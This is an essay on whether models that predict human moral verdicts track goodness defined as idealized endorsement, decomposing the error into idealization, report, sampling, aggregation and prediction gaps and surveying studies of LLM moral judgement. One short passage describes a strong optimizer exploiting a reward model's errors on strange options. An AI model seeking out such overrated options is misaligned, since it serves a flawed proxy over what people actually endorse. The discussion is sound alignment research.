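# How a Model of Human Moral Judgements Can Still Be Wrong If Goodness Is Idealized Endorsement

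## Predicting moral verdicts and defining goodness by idealized endorsement

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what goodness is and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. On a response-dependent account, to be good is to draw a certain response, such as approval, from certain people under certain conditions. Defenders of such accounts usually have in mind idealized endorsement, which is what people would approve of under specified better conditions, such as full information and impartiality, because people's ordinary responses may rest on false beliefs, haste or self-interest.

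Computer scientists have built neural networks that predict people's moral verdicts, which are judgements that something is good, bad, right or wrong. Predicting these verdicts with high accuracy does not make a network an accurate guide to goodness, even if the response-dependent account is correct and goodness depends on what people would endorse under ideal conditions. Several steps lie between the verdicts people would reach under those conditions and the network's output, and the answer can change at each step.

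### Descriptive value models

A descriptive value model is a network, or part of one, that predicts which moral verdicts people give. Its builders need not think the verdicts are correct.

A pretrained language model contains a model of human moral judgements as a by-product of its training. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare the process to rolling a die on which likelier words occupy more sides. Much of the text consists of people praising, blaming and advising one another, so the model has to learn a good deal about which acts people condemn to predict it well. How much of this knowledge appears in its answers depends on how the question is asked. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, found that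 asking a model to estimate the proportion of people who would choose each answer captures the spread of human opinion better than asking it the moral question many times and counting the replies.

Delphi is a classifier built to predict people's moral judgements. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Most of these judgements came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Given a situation, Delphi returns a positive, neutral or negative label with a short phrase. Its output is "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues released the collection without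 endorsing its contents, and they describe Delphi as a predictor of what people judge, with no claim to "moral truth".

Developers use such predictions when they train other systems with reward models. Raters compare or score a language model's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs the raters prefer. Lu (2026) describes in *Meta-ethics and AI* how the reward model then guides the language model toward responses that raters prefer. Raters also consider many things besides morality, such as clarity and usefulness, so a reward model is only partly a descriptive value model.

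### The premise

The premise that connects these networks to goodness is that x is good if and only if suitable people would endorse x under ideal conditions. Philosophers give different accounts of who the suitable people are, what counts as endorsing and which conditions are ideal. According to ideal-observer theories, such as Roderick Firth's, x is good if and only if an impartial observer who knew all the relevant facts would approve of it. Constructivists such as Sharon Street hold that x is good for a given person if and only if the judgement that it is good follows from that person's practical standpoint, meaning the whole set of their evaluative judgements. On David Lewis's dispositional theory, x is good if and only if we would be disposed to value it if we imagined it as fully as possible.

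Each of these theories makes goodness depend on what people would endorse if they were different in some way. No one has ever fully met the conditions these theories set, so developers can collect only the verdicts of people as they are, not idealized verdicts.

### From idealized verdict to output

Take a single practice and ask what share of people endorse it. At least six numbers could serve as the answer. Let V be the share who would endorse the practice under ideal conditions, and A the share who endorse it now, in their own minds. R is the share who express endorsement when they write or when someone asks them. S is the share of endorsements among the verdicts that find their way into the data, and L is the one answer that some rule extracts from those conflicting verdicts. M is what the network outputs. The distance between the output and the idealized verdict then breaks up as follows:

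M − V = (A − V) + (R − A) + (S − R) + (L − S) + (M − L)

Every letter on the right except M and V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those letters cancel. The identity therefore holds for any numbers and is not an empirical claim. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

The idealization gap, A − V, is negative when people reject something they would accept if they knew more, as when a parent condemns a vaccine because of a false story about its side effects. The report gap, R − A, arises when people express a verdict they do not hold. For example, an employee may privately approve of a strike but condemn it in front of the manager. The sampling gap, S − R, arises because most people never write or rate anything that a developer collects, and those who do may judge differently from the rest. The aggregation gap, L − S,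 comes from the rule for pooling judgements, which may, for example, keep a single label for a case even though a third of the annotators disagreed with it. The remaining term, M − L, is prediction error, the network's failure to reproduce the pooled answer in the data.

More data of the same kind shrinks only the prediction error. By the same kind I mean verdicts from the same sort of people, who answer under the same conditions, pooled by the same rule. (S here stands for the share that a given source would settle at in the long run; the scatter of a small draw counts as prediction error.)

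Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy on the Norm Bank when trained on 0.1% of the examples and 93.2% when trained on all of them. This improvement is in matching the Norm Bank's labels. Ten times as many judgements from the same crowdworkers would bring Delphi closer to those labels, but the labels would be no closer to what people would endorse under idealized conditions.

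A made-up case shows how the gaps add up. Group A makes up 60% of a population and group B the other 40%. (Group A is unrelated to the A in the identity.) Under ideal conditions, 70% of group A and 90% of group B would endorse some practice. Fewer people endorse it now, and some members of group A who do endorse it don't say so. Group A also writes 85% of the text that developers collect. The developers label each practice with the majority verdict, scored as 1 for "good" and 0 for "not good".

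| Stage | Group A | Group B | Overall | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized verdict (V) | 70% | 90% | 78% | |
| Held verdict (A) | 40% | 80% | 56% | −22 points (idealization gap) |
| Expressed verdict (R) | 25% | 80% | 47% | −9 points (report gap) |
| Sampled verdicts (S), 85% from group A and 15% from group B | 25% | 80% | 33.25% | −13.75 points (sampling gap) |
| Pooled answer (L), by majority | | | "not good" (0) | −33.25 points (aggregation gap) |
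| Output (M) of a network that reproduces the label | | | "not good" (0) | 0 points (prediction error) |

The network in the last row has learned its task perfectly. A benchmark drawn from the same corpus would give it the maximum score on this item, but its answer is 78 points away from the idealized verdict.

In this example every gap has the same sign, but gaps can also offset each other. If group B wrote 85% of the corpus instead, the share of endorsements in the data would rise to 71.75%, only 6.25 points below the idealized figure. The idealization and report gaps would be as large as before, but a sampling gap of +24.75 points would offset most of their combined effect. Such a dataset would give nearly the right answer about this practice by luck, and a wrong answer about any practice on which the two groups differed in the opposite direction.

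The size of a single gap also depends on the order of the steps. The table starts with what everyone would express and then considers whose expressions enter the data, which gives 9 points for misreport and 13.75 for sampling. Starting with the people in the corpus and then considering what they hold back gives 10 points for sampling and 12.75 for misreport. The total is 22.75 points either way, but sampling is the larger gap in the first order and misreport is the larger in the second. A claim that one gap is larger than another therefore means little until the order is fixed.

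The meaning of the 78% at the top of the table also depends on the account of goodness. For an ideal-observer theorist, it is at best a clue to what the observer would approve. A constructivist can read it as the share of people for whom the practice is good. A dispositional theorist has to ask whether 78% is enough to count as "us".

### How well models predict verdicts

Researchers have measured prediction error more than any other part of the chain, though usually indirectly. There is no recorded pooled answer to compare with a pretrained language model's output, so researchers compare the output with a new survey. The measured error therefore also depends on that survey's sample and pooling rule.

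Models predict human moral verdicts well on cases like those in their training data. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen Norm Bank examples, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for off-the-shelf models up to GPT-4. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of three newer general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Each judged 500 short cases and matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of them. The annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, 88%, so some of the remaining mismatch probably reflects divided opinion rather than a failure to learn.

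Larger models also come closer to human moral preferences, but the improvement is slow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, are from human preferences in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 20% closer to the human answers. This curve explains half of the variation between models.

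A model's moral ratings can agree closely with people's overall and still contain errors of degree. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes research in which Matthew Grizzard and co-workers compared two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings correlated highly, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models were clearly off. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. A correlation does not detect this exaggeration, because it stays high as long as both sets of ratings rise and fall together. The error hardly matters for sorting acts into good and bad, but it matters a great deal for deciding which of two wrongs is worse.

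A harder test is to change the cases. Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from earlier research on moral judgement and altered a few words in each to change its meaning. They had 374 Americans and four models rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original wording, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. For instance, people gave 2.6 to a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones, while GPT-4o-mini gave 3.86 and 3.81.

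Dillion and colleagues object that many of the new sentences make little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They asked people how confusing each scenario was and found that models agree with people more on the clear ones. Confusing sentences explain part of the drop, but GPT-4o-mini also missed the change in the sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners, which is clear. The models' age is a better reason for caution. None of the four that Schröder and colleagues tested is close to the state of the art in late 2026, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

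More recently, Machidon and colleagues studied the reasons behind verdicts by asking annotators and models to name the moral principles at stake in cases they judged wrong. They measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose divided by the number that either chose. On everyday cases, the overlap was higher between two of the leading models (0.69) than between two people (0.42) or between a person and a model (0.35).

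Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar split with a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's character. But people rated the physician's wish to help others about the same whether the physician reported or kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model rated it higher when the physician reported, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility toward the colleague in the physician who reported, and the models showed no consistent change. A model that reaches the human verdict but attributes kinder motives may disagree with people when the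 verdict depends on motives.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same pattern in four much newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also examined a smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. For self-interest and intent to harm, the unflattering motives, the internal signal was weak and the model's rating agreed with it. For duty and concern for others, the rating was well above the internal signal. When the physician reported to the hospital, the signal for duty was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, on a scale where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive outright. A network's output can therefore differ from what a descriptive value model inside it represents, and prediction error can enter through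 either the internal representation or the output.

### Learning the errors along with the values

All of these are failures to match human answers, and better training can reduce them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a problem that remains when training succeeds. In a passage quoted in full in the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers therefore predicts the errors as well. The dialogue gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory. A network that predicts how visitors rate the day has to learn how much weight each part gets in memory, regardless of what the day was like to live through.

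Suppose the developers in the running example drop the majority label and train on individual verdicts with a squared penalty. An output of q then receives a penalty of (1 − q)² for every verdict of "good" and q² for every verdict of "not good". If a share p of the verdicts are "good", the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The network's output affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. The average penalty is about 0.22 for an output of 33.25%, the share in the corpus, and about 0.42 for an output of 78%, the idealized share. Training thus pushes a network away from the idealized verdict even if it starts there.

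Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups and counting how often it denied a group a right. It did so in 1.3% of cases overall and in about 6% of those that named groups by economic status, such as poor or homeless people. Rephrasing the statements with "should" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%, and Jiang and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to biases in the data. To reduce these biases, they had annotators correct Delphi's answers to some 78,000 queries, many about race and gender, which users had typed into a public demo. This was a different kind of data, chosen to fill gaps in the Norm Bank. The new version denied a right in 0.7% of cases with the original phrasing.

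In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a way things might go better. He starts with a network that has learned to predict the world in general. He gives about a 70% chance that it contains a simple internal representation of human values, because networks form simple representations of other complicated things, such as trees. Developers then train a second system on human feedback and let it use the first network's representations. The feedback reflects how developers collected it as well as people's values, so a system that modelled the collection process would score better. But if the feedback is noisy enough, the values fit it about as well as the collection process does. Since the first network already represents the values, the second system may rely on that representation and never learn to model the collection process.

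The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but bad enough to hide the process that produced them, and Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He puts the chance that the second stage works at 10% to 20% if the first succeeds, and the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%. The running example suggests one reason these figures are low. Some twenty verdicts would normally be enough to tell a share of 33.25% from one of 78%, whereas telling 50% from 52% takes about 2,500. Noise is therefore much worse at hiding large systematic errors than small ones, so the hope is weakest where the errors are largest. Even if the approach worked, the network might have represented the wrong values. A system that fell back on people's current values would avoid the errors of reporting, sampling and pooling, but it would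 still have the full idealization gap.

A system that searches a vast number of options for the one a reward model scores highest will tend to find options the model overrates, because a large error can put an option at the top as easily as real merit can. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that a reward model that is slightly off everywhere may do little harm. But if the model is accurate on almost everything people have rated and badly wrong about a few strange options, a strong optimizer will find those options.

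## The distance between actual and idealized judgement

No one can measure the idealization gap directly, since no one can collect idealized verdicts. But psychologists have measured how much verdicts change when they vary one condition at a time, such as the wording of a case or the time people have to answer. Political scientists have gone further and estimated how a whole population would answer if its members knew more.

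### What idealization removes

On most accounts, ideal conditions remove some mix of factual ignorance, partiality, poor imagination, incoherence and haste. All five affect the verdicts people actually give.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, illustrates factual ignorance with a man named Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. The mistake is in his beliefs about the puppy, not in his values. Ignorance may also have changed the result of the United Kingdom's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, estimate that the country would have voted to stay if its voters had known more about politics.

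Partiality means giving extra weight to oneself or to people one is close to. According to *The costs of being consequentialist*, 70% of participants endorsed helping a family member over impartially helping a greater number of people. The figure was 83% when the help was money and 55% when it was time. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes experiments on partiality toward oneself. Participants chose between two principles for distributing help, one that favoured the worst-off and one that produced the largest total benefit. Some chose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether their own position would be good or bad. The researchers then changed people's positions, so that some would lose the help under the principle they had picked. In three of the studies, the odds of sticking with the principle were between 3.3 and 8.6 times as high for people who had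 chosen behind the veil. A fourth study found no difference. So when people know their own position, part of what they endorse seems to be their own advantage. Partiality toward one's family is harder to classify as a defect. An ideal observer is impartial by definition, but a constructivist may count love for one's children as part of a person's practical standpoint.

A person can know every relevant fact and still fail to imagine those facts vividly. In another of Carlsmith's cases, a man knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate if he pictured those lives more vividly. Poor imagination may also explain a result that Schwitzgebel and Cushman report in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees,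 497 of them in philosophy, to rate ways of stopping a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, pushing a hiker into its path averaged 5.3, and pulling a lever to drop someone into its path averaged 4.5. One person dies in either case. Perhaps people picture a shove more vividly than a lever, or they think physical contact makes a killing worse. Better imagination would remove the difference only if the first explanation is correct, and the ratings don't show whether it is.

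Schwitzgebel and Cushman mainly studied incoherence. Their participants read about a disaster that would kill, say, 800 people and chose between a safe programme and a gamble. In one wording, 200 people would be saved under the safe programme, and the gamble gave a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In the other, 600 people would die under the safe programme, and the gamble gave a three-in-four chance that all 800 would die. The two wordings describe the same options, but 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved and 79% chose it when they read about people dying. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%.

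The order of the cases mattered too. Many people think it is worse to push the hiker than to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. Among all participants, 24% rated the two acts equally bad when they read about the switch first, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. Philosophers who specialized in ethics were no less affected by the order.

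Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected reflection and expertise to reduce these effects. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest (a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49), but wording and order influenced them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

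The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such choices may be rational. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" might take it to mean at least 200, and someone who reads that 600 will die might take it to mean at least 600. The safe programme is then better under the first wording and worse under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then appear in the second disaster each person read about, where the wording was switched, but choices there moved closer to an even split. They add that experts on framing would probably know the numbers are exact.

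A minute and a half is little time to reflect, so the experiment does not show what a month of reflection would do. But it is evidence against assuming that experts are already close to idealized conditions. It also shows why correcting for incoherence is difficult, since coherence requires a philosopher to make the same choice under both wordings but does not determine which choice. The share of philosophers who would make a given choice under idealized conditions could be 32%, 79% or some other figure, and a descriptive value model trained on one wording will learn the answers philosophers give to that wording.

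In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave 119 female undergraduates in Japan five seconds to decide whether to divert a train from five people onto one. In that time, 52.9% chose to divert it, which is the utilitarian verdict because it leads to the fewest deaths. That share fell to 43.7% when the students answered again with no time limit, and to 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four. Earlier research, most of it in Western countries, had suggested that people under time pressure are less willing to sacrifice one person for five.

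Hashimoto and colleagues link the fall to a reluctance to take responsibility. Students who agreed more strongly with statements such as "I don't want to be responsible for harming one person" were less likely to divert the train, whereas beliefs about dignity and rights had no consistent effect. But the students read these statements between their first and second answers, which may have prompted them to think about responsibility. All the students also answered in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of extra time from that of answering twice.

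More thought changed these verdicts but did not clearly improve them. The 37.0% figure is closer to the idealized figure than 52.9% is if the students came to understand what it means to cause a death, but it may be further away if they became more worried about what others in the group would think.

### Changes without reasons

People also change their verdicts when nothing about the case or the conditions has changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each dilemma on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.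 Of the individual ratings, 49% changed, and 14% switched between saying the act should be done and saying it should not. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, and 54% of the participants made at least one.

Someone who thinks a dilemma over for a week and finds a better argument ought to change their verdict, and the change may bring them closer to their idealized verdict. To test whether the changes were of this kind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. A change based on a reason should usually last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking were weak predictors of who changed. Only 16% of the participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for 17% of the changed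 ratings and 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

Some of the change in participants' answers may come from the survey rather than from their moral views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that participants may not take invented dilemmas as seriously as real ones, and that their judgements in real life could be steadier. They also note that other questionnaires about morality give similar correlations over time, which counts against the suggestion that such dilemmas are unusually confusing.

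In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found comparable instability in a more practical setting. They asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The descriptions included each patient's number of dependent children, past drinking, years on the waiting list and expected gain in years of life. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants appeared to consider fewer features over time, while others changed in no clear pattern.

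Keswani and colleagues also trained simple models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. They conclude that developers need to distinguish a person who has adopted a new value from one who is tired, and that they can't do this from a record of choices alone. The same distinction matters for idealization, which should keep changes that come from better reasons and discard those that come from fatigue.

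A short calculation shows how much random instability could distort the verdict of a whole population. Suppose that everyone has a settled view and that each answer lands on the wrong side of it with probability e. Two answers from the same person then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% gives an e of about 7.6%. If a share p of people have a settled view in favour of a practice, the share who answer in favour is

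p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

With e at 7.6%, the observed share is about 15% closer to an even split than the settled share. A settled share of 78% would appear as 74%, and one of 56% as 55%. Random instability therefore shrinks a majority but cannot reverse it. Influences that push everyone in the same direction can distort the observed share far more, as when the wording of the disaster problem moved the philosophers' answers by 47 points.

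The calculation depends on the assumption that people have settled views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that people whose judgements change arbitrarily have no underlying values guiding them, in which case they may have no verdict to idealize.

### Estimating what informed people would endorse

Researchers know how to imitate the removal of ignorance better than they know how to imitate the other parts of idealization. Asking people what they would think if they knew more is unlikely to work, since they cannot say how facts they have never heard would affect them. People also tend to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which is known as the third-person effect (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, 2026).

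Political scientists have developed an indirect method that estimates people's "enlightened preferences". They apply it to votes and policy opinions, not moral verdicts, but the method would be the same for either. It requires a survey that records each person's opinion, background and knowledge, and it has four steps:

1. Score each person's knowledge with a quiz.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's opinion from their knowledge and their background, such as age, education and income.
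3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum and leave their background as it is.
4. Use the model to predict everyone's opinion again, and compare the new total with the actual one.

Let f(k, x) be the probability that a person with knowledge k and background x supports a proposal. The average of f(k, x) over the population, using each person's real k, reproduces actual support. The same average with everyone's k set to the maximum estimates informed support. The first average minus the second estimates the idealization gap, or at least the part that comes from ignorance.

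Background matters because informed people are not a random sample of the population. Imagine a country that is half rural and half urban. In the countryside, 20% of people are well informed, and support for a proposal is 40% among them and 55% among the rest. In the cities, 50% are well informed, and support is 30% among them and 40% among the rest. Actual support is 43.5%. Polling only the informed would give 33%, partly because most of them live in cities. The enlightened-preferences method assigns each group the level of support found among its informed members, 40% for all rural people and 30% for all urban people, which makes 35% overall.

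Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen applied the method to the 2016 referendum, using a 2017 survey of 2,067 people. The quiz had six true-or-false statements, for example that polling stations close at 10 p.m. on election day and that only taxpayers may vote in a general election. They counted people as fully informed if they got all six right, which 26% of the sample did. The model took account of gender, age, education, income, ethnicity, religion, social class and marital status. The actual leave vote was 51.9%. The model estimated that it would have been 41.3% if everyone had been fully informed, a drop of 10.6 points and enough to change the outcome. A second version that also held party loyalty fixed gave 42.2%.

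The gap is unusually large. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen cite earlier estimates of 2 to 5 points for US presidential elections, and averages of 2.3 points for Canadian elections, 2.7 for Swedish elections and 3.5 for European Parliament elections. They also note that knowledge does not consistently favour one party or ideology across these studies, so a developer could not correct for ignorance by shifting every answer in the same direction.

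One objection is that the quiz doesn't test knowledge of the European Union. A voter can know when polling stations close and still be badly wrong about trade or immigration. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen answer that the quiz is a sign of wider knowledge. Scores on such quizzes agree well with interviewers' impressions of how much people know, and the estimated effects are smaller in groups expected to be well informed, such as university graduates.

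A harder problem is that informed people may differ from others in ways the survey did not record. Suppose, as the survey cannot rule out, that people who trust public institutions both follow politics more closely and like the European Union more. Setting everyone's quiz score to the maximum would then make the model predict that distrustful people would vote like trusting people, and an effect of trust would look like an effect of knowledge.

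Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimate what people would choose if they knew certain things, which can differ from what people would do if someone told them those things. This is their reply to those who might object that the referendum campaign offered plenty of information and many voters ignored it. Out of loyalty to one side, a voter may refuse to believe a true report that would change their vote if they believed it. Idealized endorsement likewise concerns the verdict of a person who has the facts, however hard it would be to convince people of them.

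Deliberative polling avoids the statistical assumptions by informing real people. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed it, surveys a representative group and gives them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues and question competing experts, then take the survey again. The change in the group's opinions reflects the new facts, the time to think, and having to listen to people unlike themselves. But because participants deliberate together, their answers may also respond to social pressure, as those of Hashimoto and colleagues' students may have done.

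*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both methods to the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates, even though the methods have different weaknesses. Knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but much of the effect cancelled out because people moved in opposite directions. The group's overall opinion shifted only modestly on most issues, but substantially on a significant minority.

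If moral verdicts behave the same way, ignorance will add little to the idealization gap on most questions and a lot on a few, and it will be hard to predict which. The gap will also be larger for individuals than for the population. This matters for constructivists because a dataset could have the right overall share of endorsements even if many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

Developers can also try to improve verdicts as they collect them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model talked with each of 30 participants about how a simulated agent or a self-driving car should behave. It guessed which features of a situation the person cared about, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. A model that read this dialogue predicted the person's later judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one that read answers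 collected without reflective dialogue. But the participants labelled the test cases only after the dialogue, so we can't tell from the experiment how far reflection moved their verdicts or whether it moved them toward the idealized ones.

### Predicting the change with a language model

Deliberative polls are expensive, and no one could hold one for every moral question. A cheaper alternative is to ask a language model how people would judge a practice after learning more about it. The model would need to predict how people revise their opinions as well as what their opinions are.

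Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They built a persona for each voter by instructing a language model to answer as someone of that voter's party, age, race, education, income and so on. Each persona answered survey questions with and without the balanced briefing materials. The clearest differences appeared on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether they "just don't know enough". The table gives the average change on a 0 to 10 scale, where a positive number means more hostility.

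| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

People became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three other models moved in the same direction as people but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on four of the five questions about opponents, but on only 12 of the 47 questions about policy.

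The comparison is not quite like for like, because the voters also took part in discussions, while the personas only read the briefings. But this difference doesn't explain why three of the models overshot. If discussion produced most of the human change, the briefings alone would have moved people by less than 0.21, and those models would have overshot by more.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then both shifted by −0.75, more than three times as much as people did after the real event. More than half of Gemini's original shift could therefore be a reaction to long text in the prompt, whatever its subject. The political briefings moved Gemini by −0.61 and GPT-5.1 by +1.25 relative to the irrelevant articles.

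Developers have since released stronger models than these five. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though these are no longer the strongest either. The researchers asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three comments from an online debate and then gave their view again. Six models were used to predict each person's second answer.

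The results were better than Wali and Tayyab's. When the models were given a person's first answer, five of the six showed no significant tendency to err in one direction. The average size of the error was between 0.64 and 0.90 of a step on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But when the models had to infer the first answer from a person's age, personality and other traits, all six failed. The models also predicted frequent, small changes of view, whereas people usually kept their view and occasionally changed it a lot.

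Two details limit what a developer could do with such predictions. The models' errors partly cancelled out across the three topics, and Pohl and colleagues found differences from the human answers when they looked at topics separately. Someone who wants the idealized verdict on one practice needs the prediction for that practice to be right, not just the average over many. Pohl and colleagues also warn that predictions could drift over several rounds. The models did well only with accurate starting views, and after the first round they would be starting from their own guesses. Idealization may take many rounds of learning and reconsidering, so small errors in each could add up.

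### Whether the gap has a single size

All these estimates come from people who know a little more, or think a little longer, than usual. The enlightened-preferences method can set knowledge no higher than the top of its quiz, because it has no data beyond that point. In the referendum study, the top level is the knowledge of the best-informed quarter of the British public, and giving everyone that much lowered estimated support for leaving by 10.6 points. With still more knowledge, support might have continued to fall, levelled off or risen again. No survey of actual people can show which, or what would happen with full information, if a human being could have it at all. A quiz can measure knowledge because its questions have right answers, but researchers have no good scale for other defects, such as a lack of imagination or impartiality.

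Carlsmith raises a more basic problem. He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after an idealization procedure, which had been roughly his own best guess. Defenders of this view need some way to tell idealization from brainwashing, since both change what a person values. They cannot say that the right procedure is the one that leads to the right values, because on their view the procedure is what makes the values right.

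One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person, and Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate. But knowing all the facts does not settle how to resolve a conflict between two things a person wants, or how much weight to give a simple principle that clashes with a strong intuition. The order in which a person learns the facts may also affect what they conclude. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns of its effect has to decide whether an idealized version of them would have read it. They may regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it gave them insight.

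Another option is to choose the procedure according to people's present attitudes. But many people have no settled view about how they ought to reflect, and those who do may be mistaken. For example, someone might favour a procedure that fixes their current beliefs early and never exposes them to contrary evidence. If their present preference determines which procedure is correct, favouring this one cannot be an error.

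Replying that such a person would choose a better procedure if they were idealized is circular, since it relies on a procedure that no one has yet specified. Carlsmith argues that it isn't enough to require that the idealized person approve of the procedure that produced them, because "self-ratification is too cheap". If someone brainwashed you into caring about nothing but paperclips, you might well approve of the brainwashing afterward.

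If Carlsmith is right, V, the share of people who would endorse a practice under ideal conditions, may differ between acceptable idealization procedures, and so may the idealization gap. In the train dilemma, for example, the gap between the students' quick verdicts and their idealized ones is 9.2 points if the ideal is unhurried private thought, and 15.9 points if the ideal includes discussion. The data give no reason to prefer either ideal.

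Carlsmith considers two replies in defense of the view. The first is that the different procedures might eventually lead to the same values, at least for a given person, so the choice between them would not matter. This is possible, but the evidence so far offers little support, because the order and wording of cases still influenced philosophers who had studied those cases. The second reply is to accept some vagueness. There are bald people even though no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. Similarly, few of the people you might become through reflection would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for you even if those people disagreed about much else.

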